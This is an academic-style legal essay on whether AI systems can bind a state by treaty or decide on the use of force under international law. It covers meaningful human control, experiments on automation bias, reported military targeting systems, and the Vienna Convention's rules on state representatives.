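# Whether AI Systems Can Lawfully Bind a State by Treaty or Decide to Use Force

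## How states make decisions, and the argument for keeping them human

International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding in their dealings with one another. Two of the gravest decisions a state can make under those rules are to conclude a treaty, which may commit it for decades, and to use armed force. Until now, people such as presidents, ministers, diplomats and generals have made both kinds of decision. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do some of the preparatory work. Governments use them to digest large amounts of data, model negotiating scenarios and look for possible compromises, according to The Star's *Can AI broker peace?* (2026). A system that makes the decision itself is a fairly short technical step away, and lawyers disagree about whether the law allows it.

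Lewis and Sweeney (2025), in *Exercising Cognitive Agency*, a legal paper from Harvard Law School, found no rule of international law that expressly deals with the use of AI in war. Any answer on whether AI can lawfully make a state's decisions has to come from rules written with people in mind.

### How a state acts

A state, like a company, is a legal person that can hold rights and owe duties in its own name, and these outlast whoever is in office. Also like a company, it needs somebody to sign documents and give orders on its behalf, usually after a ministry has prepared a draft, a cabinet has debated it and perhaps a parliament has voted. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, wrote in 1923 that states "can act only by and through their agents and representatives". The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies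 international law, repeated the sentence in its 2001 commentary on when a state is responsible for a wrong.

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the rules for making and keeping treaties, an agreement can be a treaty whether its title is "convention", "protocol" or something else. A state becomes bound by giving its consent through a formal act such as signature or ratification. Signature alone is often not enough. The *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, from the nuclear agency IAEA, explains that when a treaty requires ratification, signing it shows only a willingness to continue the process. Meanwhile, the signatory must do nothing that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The person who signs normally holds a high office or carries full powers, a document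 naming the state's representative. Once the treaty is in force, the state must perform it in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for not doing so.

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, with two exceptions. The UN Security Council may authorise force once it has determined that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and considers that milder measures would not be enough. Under Article 51, a state may also defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. An armed attack is usually understood as a use of force that is serious in its scale and effects. Customary law, the unwritten law based on what states do and accept as binding, also requires force in self-defence to be necessary, meaning that no other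 reasonable way of meeting the attack exists, and proportionate, meaning that it goes no further than the purpose of defence justifies. Together these rules form the law on the resort to force, or *jus ad bellum*.

International humanitarian law (IHL) is a separate body of rules on how the parties fight once an armed conflict exists. It protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded on every side, whoever started the war. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *jus ad bellum and jus in bello* gives a practical reason for keeping IHL separate from the law on when states may use force: each side will claim to be the victim of aggression, and if the protections depended on settling that dispute, nobody would apply them. Whether a state complies with IHL therefore doesn't depend on whether it went to war lawfully.

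The word "proportionality" causes confusion because it means different things in the two bodies of law. Proportionality in self-defence compares a state's whole response with the aim of stopping the attack. Proportionality in attack, the IHL rule, compares the civilian harm a commander expects from a particular strike with the military advantage expected from it. A system that handled the second comparison well might still be of no use for the first. As Roscini (2026) points out in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, most legal writing on military AI concerns IHL. The decision to start using force has had much less attention.

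### From advice to decision

On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The word "involved" is broad enough to cover both a person who reads an AI summary before ordering a strike and a person who watches a screen while software fires.

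Decision-support systems, which inform or recommend while a person formally decides, are at the low end of a scale of AI involvement in state decisions. Roscini distinguishes descriptive systems, which organise data, from predictive ones, which forecast, and prescriptive ones, which also recommend action. Two examples, neither of which produces binding output, are the Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator in diplomacy and Project Maven in the military. As Guru describes the simulator for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, the user enters preferences on territory, security, justice and economics, and the AI drafts an agreement and scores how acceptable each element would be to Russia, Ukraine, the United States and the European Union. Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense launched in 2017, uses machine learning to pick out objects of interest in drone and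 surveillance video.

Supervised autonomy goes further, with the system carrying out the task while a person watches, steps in when needed, or finishes the job. For treaties, this is still a forecast. Andrew Moore of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggests in Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025) that AIs might one day open a negotiation and leave the human negotiators to "hash out the final pieces". Air defence has used supervised autonomy for some time. In Israel's Iron Dome, software analyses incoming threats, helps decide which to intercept and works out when to launch, while a human crew supervises.

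At the far end is the machine-made decision, where an AI system rather than a person settles the content in the particular case. No government is publicly known to have concluded a treaty this way. The nearest parallel is in commerce. Walmart uses a chatbot from the company Pactum to renegotiate terms with smaller suppliers, and the bot closes most of the negotiations it handles, according to Digital Watch's *AI chatbots begin to bargain on our behalf*. Two trade ministries could make a treaty this way if they set some limits for their AI agents and agreed in advance that whatever text the agents settled on would take effect.

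*Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (Deeks, Lubell and Murray, 2018) gives a military example, a cyber defence system that strikes back. Its programmers would need it to judge whether an incoming operation amounts to an armed attack, launch a matching response, and keep that response within the rules on necessity and proportionality. Cyber operations move so fast that a human may have no time to take part. If two states ran such systems, they might be at war with each other before either government noticed.

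Autonomous weapon systems, which identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention in those tasks, also belong at the far end, but for a narrower decision. On a broad definition they are not new; *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) counts anti-radiation missiles and many loitering munitions among them. A missile that picks its own target makes a decision about an attack within a war that a government chose to fight, whereas the cyber system that strikes back makes one about whether there will be a war at all.

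A system's position on the scale depends on how its users configure and command it as well as on the software, so a program that only gives advice in one headquarters can make the decisions in another. The scale also concerns who makes a commitment, not who carries it out. *Treaty-Following AI*, for example, proposes AI agents that follow their government's instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. These agents would only be carrying out a commitment that states had already made.

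### Effect, lawfulness and responsibility

People who say that a machine "cannot" decide to go to war or sign a treaty may mean that the decision would have no legal effect, that letting a machine make it would break a rule, or that nobody could properly answer for it. These three claims are often treated as one, but some can be true while others are false.

Even when no AI is involved, one signature can have three separate legal and political results. If a foreign minister signs a treaty that her parliament has told her not to sign, the treaty may well bind the state, because foreign ministers can represent it without special authorisation and domestic law is generally no excuse. She may also have broken her country's constitution, and she or the prime minister may have to resign.

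Suppose a government's software accepts a fisheries treaty overnight, before any official has read the final text. The question of legal effect is whether the state has consented. For human beings, the Vienna Convention provides that an act by a person without authority to represent the state is "without legal effect" unless the state later confirms it. That rule does not determine whether the person did wrong. The question of lawfulness is whether the government broke an international rule by leaving the matter to software, and anyone who claims it did would have to identify the rule. The question of responsibility is who must answer to the fishing fleet or to the other state.

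Legal effect works differently for force than for treaties, because a court cannot undo a missile strike by declaring it void. The open questions about effect are whether the launch counts as the state's own use of force and whether the state may invoke self-defence to justify it. The question of lawfulness is whether a strike that passes every test of necessity and proportionality could still be illegal because no person applied the tests. For responsibility, the rules of attribution determine which conduct counts as a state's, while criminal law determines whether an individual is guilty. *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain* (Yang, 2025) treats these as separate legal assessments. A state might therefore owe compensation for a launch even if no court could convict anyone for it.

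### The argument for human-only decisions

The human-agency requirement is the claim that certain legal decisions must be made by a human who understands them and can answer for them. Lewis and Sweeney give a careful version of it for IHL. Other writers supply the parts about the resort to force, and the extension to treaties is mostly by analogy. The version below combines these to cover all three areas.

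1. International law addresses its duties to states and people, not to machines.
2. Some of the decisions it governs call for evaluative judgement.
3. Such judgement needs an agent who understands reasons and can answer for the choice.
4. AI systems are not such agents.
5. Accountability cannot pass to a machine.

Defenders of the argument conclude from these premises that states may not delegate such decisions to AI systems. Many also conclude that there should be an explicit categorical prohibition. Each step in the argument depends on something left unstated.

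**Premise 1** has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that machines owe no legal duties. Ten states, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, endorsed it in a 2024 working paper, writing that IHL binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not machines". But this does not rule out using machines, since soldiers may use rifles, which also owe no duties. The argument requires the strong form, that only human beings can carry out a state's obligations on its behalf, which Lewis and Sweeney qualify with "arguably". They trace the idea to a time when a state had no other way of acting. For the strong form to be true, that practical fact must have become a legal condition. The condition must also apply to treaties and the resort to force, which their paper does not cover.

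**Premise 2** concerns the kind of judgment the rules require. Some legal tests depend on facts that an instrument could measure, such as whether a ship has crossed a boundary. Others depend on whether force is "necessary", whether civilian harm is "excessive", or whether a concession is worth making. Roscini calls necessity and proportionality abstract and highly dependent on context, and thinks they would be very hard to translate into code. Deeks and colleagues see the same difficulty, since a programmer would have to turn contested concepts into precise instructions. But better technology could remove that difficulty. A lasting requirement for human decisions must rest on the stronger claim that applying these tests means making a value choice that no amount of data can settle.

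**Premise 3** is true only if the law governs how a decision is made as well as its result. If only results matter, it makes no legal difference how a correct strike was decided on. Lewis and Sweeney hold that the process matters too. They argue that the responsible humans must carry out a "conscientious and intentional operation of mind", which means that they know of the obligation and intend to perform it in good faith. Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, reach a similar conclusion from administrative law, the law that controls officials. They argue that war is an exercise of executive power over individuals, so the state owes those individuals a proper use of discretion. The law of war permits force against a lawful target but doesn't require it, and *Programmed to Obey* (2025) gives great weight to the human capacity to show mercy and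 do better than the rules demand.

**Premise 4** is hard to state precisely because "agent" has several meanings. *AI and the future of IR*, an article on moral agency in world politics, distinguishes the agency of individual people from that of institutions and of synthetic agents such as AI systems. A state has no brain, yet lawyers treat it as answerable for what it does. Anyone who defends the premise therefore has to say what a state has that software lacks. One possible answer is that a state's understanding comes from the people in it. Defenders also have to say whether the premise covers only the systems of 2026 or any system that could ever be built, since only the second claim would support a permanent rule. Accuracy is a separate issue, and Yang expects legal and ethical barriers to delegating life-and-death decisions to remain even if machines perform as well as people or better.

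**Premise 5** has the most official backing and perhaps the least settled meaning. In 2019 the states in the UN weapons talks adopted the principle that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and the Singaporean minister Vivian Balakrishnan has said, "You can delegate work, but you cannot delegate accountability." On one reading, the people who use a machine still answer for whatever it does, so delegation leaves accountability where it was and the premise gives no reason to forbid it. On the other, delegation destroys accountability. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) observes that a system can carry out an attack but cannot form criminal intent, and Human Rights Watch sees obstacles to convicting an operator for the unpredictable acts of a machine that the operator cannot understand. Lawyers call the result a responsibility gap, meaning harm for which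 no person can fairly be held responsible because a machine's behaviour came between their actions and the harm. The argument depends on this second reading, and on the gap being one that better liability rules could not close.

Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion that states may not delegate requires one more assumption. A minister who approves a system in advance, sets its limits and switches it on has made a decision of some kind. The argument must assume that this decision is too remote from the particular treaty or strike to count as the human judgement the law requires.

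### From a requirement to a ban

That the law requires a human decision does not by itself show that states should adopt a categorical prohibition, which is a claim about what the law should be. If the requirement already exists, delegation is already unlawful, and a new treaty would need another justification, such as making the rule clearer or easier to enforce. A categorical prohibition also applies however accurate the system is and whatever the benefits in a particular case. Its defenders must therefore show that no exception is worth having, or that states would abuse any exception they were allowed, which takes more than showing that human judgement matters.

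Lewis and Sweeney accept the requirement, but their approach stops well short of a general ban. It might oblige states to limit or even prohibit some uses of AI in war, but it allows reliance on AI as long as the responsible people still exercise their own minds. The Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* reports that the draft text in the UN weapons talks likewise prohibits some systems and regulates others. Conversely, a government could reject most of the five premises, believe that current law permits machine-made decisions, and still want a ban because it fears that two automated defence systems will start a war that neither side chose.

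## What human agency means, and when an approval is a human decision

Anyone who argues for keeping certain decisions human needs a way to tell when a human has made one. This is hard because nearly every government use of AI involves someone who writes the instructions, signs the text, clicks "approve" or watches the screen. Judging whether that person has decided anything, and if so what, requires distinguishing several ideas that are easy to confuse.

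### Agency, judgement, control, oversight and responsibility

Human agency is a person's capacity to act for reasons. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) summarises an influential account by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, in which a person is responsible for a decision only if it meets two conditions. The person must be able to recognise the relevant reasons and respond to them. The decision must also come from the person's own way of deciding, and not from something like drugs or another person's manipulation. A minister who ignores good advice out of vanity is still an agent, because people can exercise agency badly.

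Judgement is the use of that capacity on a question that the facts don't settle, such as whether a concession is worth making. In the hardest cases, which Kozlovski calls "reasons underdetermination", the reasons don't favour any single option even after careful weighing, but somebody still has to choose.

Control is the power to make events follow one's intentions, by starting, limiting or stopping them. Oversight is weaker and means watching a process that someone or something else is running, with a chance to step in. Responsibility concerns who answers for the result, and Kozlovski separates three senses of it. A person is accountable if it would be fair to blame or praise her, and answerable if she is the one who can explain the decision. An act is attributable to her if it reflects her own values.

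Control, judgement and responsibility do not always go together. An operator who hits a launch button by reflex has some control but makes no judgement. An analyst who studies a strike plan and thinks it wrong has made a judgement, but she has no control if nobody has to listen to her. A minister may have to resign over something a subordinate did without telling her, which makes her responsible for a decision she never made. So a government that names an accountable officer has shown whom to blame, but it still has to show that the officer made a decision.

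Under the human-agency requirement, a person decides a matter when she understands what is at stake, could really choose otherwise, and settles it by her own judgement. She may decide less than her approval suggests, because a single click can approve both something she decided and something a machine decided.

### Meaningful human control

Much of the debate about who decides in war has used the phrase "meaningful human control". According to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, the British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase. It comes from the group's *Killer Robots* (2013), which criticised an inconsistency in British policy. The government had told Parliament that weapons would always be under human control, but its Ministry of Defence had held in a 2011 doctrine note that an unmanned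 aircraft could lawfully fire based on its own sensors, without asking a human, provided that the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles.

"Human control" could evidently mean very little, so Article 36 called for "meaningful" human control and listed requirements for each individual attack. The operator and planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting a particular target, and the likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcome.

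Article 36 (2016) later set out the two premises behind the phrase. One is that people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The other is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without clarity or awareness, is not in control in any substantial sense. Under the group's longer list, the technology should be predictable, reliable and understandable to its users, and human judgement should be timely, because information about a place goes out of date. If a system runs for long, somebody may need to be able to stop it.

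UNIDIR noticed that many people who adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" dropped its ending, "over individual attacks". Without those words, the phrase could mean control over a weapon system, over functions such as selecting targets, or over each attack. A navy can fully control whether a ship's defence system is switched on without having any control over which objects it fires at. UNIDIR also recorded the view that good design can provide enough control without a person taking part in each decision, if the system works reliably and predictably. The US Defense Department preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the UN weapons talks now use a phrase that combines judgement and control.

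Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave the idea a philosophical basis by turning Fischer and Ravizza's account into two design requirements. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The second, "tracing", requires that an investigator always be able to trace the outcome to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. Kozlovski adds that this person must understand what the system can do, appreciate her own responsibility, and have the training and technical means to act on it, so picking somebody to blame after an accident does not satisfy the tracing requirement.

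Together, these accounts require understanding, time, the power to refuse and a person who can answer for the result, but not all of them require a human decision in each case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the idea that delegating to a machine automatically removes human responsibility, and a system could meet both of their conditions while settling cases that no person looked at. The human-agency requirement is therefore stricter than at least one serious version of meaningful human control. If international law contains that requirement, a state could meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions and still breach it.

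### The minister who signs an unread text

Suppose an AI system drafts a 400-page trade agreement and a minister signs it without reading it. She knows which country it is with and roughly what it is for. Nobody is rushing her, and she could refuse. She has decided that her state should enter into the agreement, whatever it contains, but she hasn't decided its terms. If clause 212 gives up a tariff that protects her country's dairy farmers, she did not weigh that concession, and perhaps no other person did either.

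Long before AI, ministers signed treaties they had not read. The terms were still human decisions because, ordinarily, officials had argued over them, lawyers had checked them and somebody had briefed the minister on the difficult parts. The terms of an AI-drafted treaty are also human decisions if the minister's staff review the draft properly and can send it back. Otherwise, a human decides to join the treaty, but the AI has decided its terms.

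Her instructions to the system also matter. If she told it never to let a tariff fall below 5%, she decided the floor, and the software set the rates above it. The more precise her instructions, the more of the treaty she decided. Whether the signature binds the state is a separate question, and it could do so even if she could not explain a single clause.

### The officer who approves in seconds

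Unlike the minister, an officer who approves each machine recommendation after a few seconds looks at every case, but he may not have time to understand it. The time he needs depends on the question. A trained crew might need only a few seconds to confirm that an object falling towards a city is a rocket, but nobody can work out in that time whether a named man is a fighter and who else is in his house. If the officer checks only one fact, he has decided only that fact, and the rest of the recommendation takes effect without a human decision.

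The best-known reports of such approvals concern Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify suspected members of armed groups. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) summarises an investigation by +972 Magazine, which reported that Lavender produced tens of thousands of names. Intelligence officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name before a strike, in many cases confirming only that the target was male, although they knew that some of the system's identifications were wrong. One officer reportedly compared his role to a rubber stamp. If that account is right, the officers in those cases relied on Lavender's output to establish that the target was a fighter and did not check it themselves.

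The account is disputed. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write in a footnote that early reports of operators having only seconds were "likely incorrect", citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that human commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. A footnote is not enough to dismiss detailed testimony, but it is reason not to treat the 20 seconds as an established fact. Even if the footnote is right, it doesn't show that a human decided on each target. A commander who sets the confidence level at which a name counts as a target is deciding in advance about a whole class of people.

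Reports from the 2026 war against Iran describe the speed of the whole targeting process, but not how long officers spent on each target. According to Human Rights Watch, US forces reportedly used the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, together with Anthropic's language model Claude to identify priority targets and help select munitions. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that information reached senior commanders in minutes, when it used to take hours or days. They also describe an earlier use of Maven by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which 20 people performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The headcount alone doesn't show whether the saving came from removing clerical work or from removing people who would have noticed a mistake.

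### What experiments show about deference

Psychologists call the tendency to rely on automated advice more than it deserves automation bias. The opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Both can be lethal. In 1988, as Kahn and colleagues recount, the computer on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification and shot the plane down, a terrible decision that was human by any definition.

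Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on the subject in a national security setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After some practice, each participant tried ten times to identify a partly hidden aircraft as friendly or enemy, with 7 or 10 seconds per attempt. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then suggested an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could change their own. The researchers described this adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

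Participants changed their answers in about 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. In the researchers' model, the chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI seems to produce more trust than either ignorance or expertise. These figures measure how much the advice influenced people, not how much harm it did, because the adviser was often right and switching wasn't always a mistake.

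Kahn and colleagues ran the same task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the answer against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%. These rates are low partly because the total includes trials where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it in 8.3% of trials and the public in 18.2%, according to adjusted estimates.

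The two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, in about 45% of trials. That figure may include people who kept a correct answer that the AI agreed with, because the totals behind it roughly match the number of all easy rounds with AI advice. The comparison between the groups is also limited because the public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and the cadets were volunteers from one course who had not yet served as officers. The cadets' training may explain why they did better, but the study did not test that.

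Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference in a simulated drone war. In their first experiment, 135 participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemy or civilian. They then recalled how one of the images had been marked, and a humanoid robot gave its opinion before they decided whether to fire a missile at the target. The robot told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs, but not that its opinions were random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. Their accuracy was 72.1% before the robot's advice and fell to 53.8% in the cases where it disagreed, little better than chance.

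The gap between 58% and 8% probably has a lot to do with what people could check. The cadets had the aircraft's features and a guide to compare them with, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. Those who deferred to the robot had also been less sure of their first answers than those who did not. An officer who sees a name and a score, but not the evidence behind them, is closer to the position of Holbrook's participants. Telling him that the final decision is his may not help much, since they were told the same thing.

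People also defer to human advisers. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced a dilemma about sacrificing soldiers or civilians. After advice to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed again. The sample is small, and some cadets may have changed their answer simply because they were asked twice. Still, if following advice meant that a person had not decided, many decisions that ministers make on the advice of civil servants would not count as the ministers' own.

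These experiments show that a compulsory human approval sometimes adds little independent judgement, especially when the person can't check the answer. They can't show how often this happens in war, where the person approving would have training and orders, feel fear, and face real people. A high rate of agreement also can't prove that any particular approval was given without independent judgement. An officer who accepts 99 recommendations out of 100 may have examined all 100 and found 99 sound.

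### The commander who authorises in advance

Suppose a commander approves a class of responses rather than a single one. She authorizes the system to shoot down any missile of a certain type that heads for the fleet, and to strike back if a cyber operation amounts to an armed attack. Three weeks later, while she is asleep, one of these conditions is met and the system responds.

There is a good case that the commander decided this. People make conditional decisions all the time. Someone who sets up a standing order for the rent has decided to pay in March, even if they never think about it that month. The commander understood the plan, could have refused it and is easy to trace. She may also have thought it through much better than a tired officer at a console could have. In *Algorithms of war*, Stewart and Hinds (2023), two advisers at the Red Cross, stress that people need time to understand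 a complex situation and develop alternatives. This is usually an argument against fast machines, but it also favours decisions that people make early and carefully. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Roorda, who holds that NATO's existing procedures for planning attacks can keep autonomous weapons under meaningful human control.

Critics reply that the commander has set a policy without deciding the individual case. Article 36 argued in 2013 that humans would set some parameters for any autonomous weapon anyone imagines, "yet that alone is clearly not sufficient human control". If it were sufficient, the requirement would exclude no weapon. Scholars including O'Connell and Asaro therefore insist on a "near-time decision" by a human operator to start each attack, partly because civilians may move into the area after the commander signs the order, or her aims may change. Article 36 adds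 that in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer period of operation always mean less control. It also sees advance programming as a breach of the case-by-case approach in the law of war, a claim that depends on what that law requires of those who plan attacks.

Defenders of advance authorisation can answer that every decision is general to some extent. A pilot who releases a bomb relies on a prediction of what will be there when it lands. Article 36 itself accepts that one attack may cover several objects, as long as it has some limits in space, time or concept. If so, the dispute is about how far ahead and how broadly a person may decide, and calling one order a "policy" and another a "decision" doesn't settle it.

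A better guide is what the order leaves open. The standing order for the rent fixes the date and the amount, so it leaves the bank's computer nothing to judge. The missile order leaves the machine only to measure type, speed and direction. If the sensors work and the situation hasn't changed, the commander's decision covers the case. The cyber order leaves open whether an intrusion is grave enough to be an armed attack and what response would be proportionate, so the commander has decided only that the machine should judge. If she had given the same vague order to a lieutenant, a second human would have decided about the particular intrusion, but when she gives it to a machine, no human does.

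Even a precise order can remain in force after the reasons for it have gone. Suppose the two governments agree a ceasefire on Tuesday, and the missile on Wednesday is a test that went astray. The condition is met, but the commander might no longer want to fire. Her authorisation is still a decision about Wednesday's missile if she, or somebody acting for her, was following events and could have withdrawn it.

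### The supervisor who never uses the veto

A supervisor who can veto a machine's actions but never does could be doing her job perfectly. If she examines each action, has the time and authority to stop it, and finds nothing wrong, she decides each time to let it go ahead. If she has stopped paying attention, she makes no decision about the individual cases. Her only decision was to leave the system running, and even that may have been her superiors' decision.

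Human supervision of air defence systems has failed in practice. In 2003, US Patriot batteries twice fired on friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified as attacking missiles. Horowitz and Kahn count three deaths and blame a chain of human and machine failures, including an organisational habit of defaulting to the automatic settings. Stewart and Hinds cite a later investigation that found the training had taught operators to trust the software. The crews had the power to refuse, but their organisation had discouraged them from using it.

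Better software may make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. They also cite evidence that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which gives a supervisor a reason not to intervene. Their own experiment could not test for failures to act, because its participants only had to react to advice, whereas a supervisor has to notice a problem that nobody has pointed out.

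An attentive supervisor differs from an inattentive one in what she would have done if the machine had been wrong. If the system has made no obvious mistakes, we can't tell the two apart from its records, because both will have approved everything. A defence ministry could test for the difference by planting false targets during exercises and counting how many the supervisor rejects.

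## Who can give a state's consent to a treaty

Under treaty law, a signer's thoughts have little effect on whether the state is bound. A foreign minister can bind her state to a treaty she hasn't read. If an AI system's consent to a treaty is invalid, the reason must lie in the rules on who may act for a state and how, which are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. No international court has ruled on whether an AI system can express a state's consent under those rules. No state is publicly known to have named an AI system as its representative, or to have taken a formal position on whether a state may do so.

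### How a person's act becomes the state's

Under Article 6, every state has the capacity to conclude treaties. But a state can't physically sign one, so the Convention also needs rules on whose acts count as the state's.

Article 2(1)(c) defines full powers as a document designating "a person or persons" to represent the state. Under Article 7(1), a person who produces this document can adopt a text (settle its wording), authenticate it (certify the wording as final) and express the state's consent to be bound. States can also do without the document if their practice or the circumstances show that they meant to treat "that person" as the representative.

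Article 7(2) lists the people who represent a state because of the office they hold. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can perform every act in the making of a treaty. Ambassadors can only adopt the text of a treaty between their own state and the one where they serve, and delegates to a conference can only adopt the text of a treaty there. A trade minister is not on the list and normally needs full powers to sign. Under Article 8, an unauthorised signature has no effect unless the state confirms it afterwards.

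International law determines who can give a state's consent to a treaty. Hutchinson argues this in *The Juridical Nature of Article 7 of the Vienna Convention*, against those who saw the rules as diplomatic custom or left the matter to each country's own law. National law matters only where international law refers to it, so a parliament could not make an AI system the country's treaty representative simply by passing a statute.

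Under Articles 11 to 16, a state may consent by signing, exchanging documents, ratifying, accepting, approving or acceding, or by "any other means if so agreed". The last option matters most for AI because it lets the negotiating states agree on a method of their own.

Articles 46 to 51 cover consent that has gone wrong.

| Article | What went wrong | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | The consent broke the state's own law on who may conclude treaties | The breach was manifest, and the rule was of fundamental importance |
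| 47 | The representative ignored a specific limit on his authority | The other negotiating states knew of the limit beforehand, because the state had notified them |
| 48 | The state was mistaken about a fact or situation | The mistake was an essential basis of its consent, and the state neither contributed to it nor had warning of it |
| 49 | Another negotiating state committed fraud | The fraud induced the state to conclude the treaty |
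| 50 | Another negotiating state corrupted the representative, directly or indirectly | The corruption procured the consent |
| 51 | Somebody coerced the representative with acts or threats against him | The coercion procured the consent |

Under Article 42, a state can challenge its consent only through the Convention, whose grounds for invalidity do not include haste, inattention, incompetence or the absence of a human decision. Anyone who thinks that a machine-made acceptance does not bind the state must therefore argue that it never amounted to consent, and Articles 7 and 8 are the obvious provisions to start with.

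### What the minister of Bahrain had in mind

The leading case on judging a state's consent by outward evidence is the International Court of Justice's *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994). The two countries disagreed about islands, shoals and their maritime boundary, and Saudi Arabia had been mediating since 1976. At a summit in Doha in December 1990, the foreign ministers of all three countries signed a document headed "Minutes". It reaffirmed earlier commitments, gave the Saudi king until May 1991 to find a solution, and allowed the parties to take the dispute to the Court after that. No solution was found, so Qatar went to the Court. Bahrain objected that the Minutes were only a record of a meeting.

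Bahrain's foreign minister backed this up by stating that he had never considered himself to be committing his country to a binding agreement, and that he couldn't have done so because Bahrain's constitution required a law before a treaty about its territory took effect. The Court found it unnecessary to consider what he might have intended. It looked at the terms of the Minutes and the circumstances in which the ministers had drawn them up, and found that the Minutes were an international agreement because they listed commitments to which the parties had consented. The Court also rejected Bahrain's argument that the parties' later conduct showed they had never regarded the Minutes as a treaty. The vote on this point was 15 to 1, according to the International Court of Justice's summary of the case.

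This weakens the case for making a human's understanding a condition of consent. If the foreign minister's account of what he intended could not undo his signature, it is hard to see why a minister's failure to consider one clause of a long treaty should. It also suggests that a court would interpret a machine's message by asking what the text and the circumstances would have conveyed to the other side.

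In *Qatar v Bahrain*, the signatory was a foreign minister, who plainly had authority to represent Bahrain under Article 7. The Court declined to inquire into his state of mind, but nobody doubted that he had a mind, so the ruling does not establish that a signatory can lack one. Who may sign still depends on the text of the Convention.

### Whether "person" means a human being

Hutchinson agrees with Shabtai Rosenne that Article 7 is the only article that connects treaties with the actions of "actual human beings". Rosenne made this point in 1965 as a member of the International Law Commission, which was then drafting the Convention.

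Taken literally, Rosenne's remark is wrong, because Articles 50 and 51 plainly concern human beings too. Article 50 deals with the corruption of a representative, and only someone with interests of his own can accept a bribe. Article 51 voids consent obtained from a representative through acts or threats "directed against him". Rosenne was right in a narrower sense, because these two articles apply only once it is clear who the representative is, and only Article 7 provides that link between a state and its representative. Articles 50 and 51 do show that the drafters expected the representative to be human.

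The first reading of the Convention builds on that expectation. Under Article 31, an interpreter gives a treaty's words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. A "person" who produces documents, holds office and can be bribed or threatened is a human being. Hutchinson assumes this when he writes that states can act only through human beings. On this reading, a machine could never represent a state, however capable it was.

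Some of the evidence for this reading is weaker than it looks. Article 7 calls the representative "he", but the matching article of a 1986 convention on treaties with international organisations says "that person" instead, so the pronoun is weak evidence, although both articles use the noun "person". Articles 50 and 51 protect a state whose consent was obtained by corrupting or coercing its representative. They don't imply that a representative must be corruptible, since a diplomat who could not be bribed would still be a diplomat. These articles do show that the drafters had only people in mind. It is harder to say whether they meant to exclude everything else, because in 1969 there was no alternative to a human representative.

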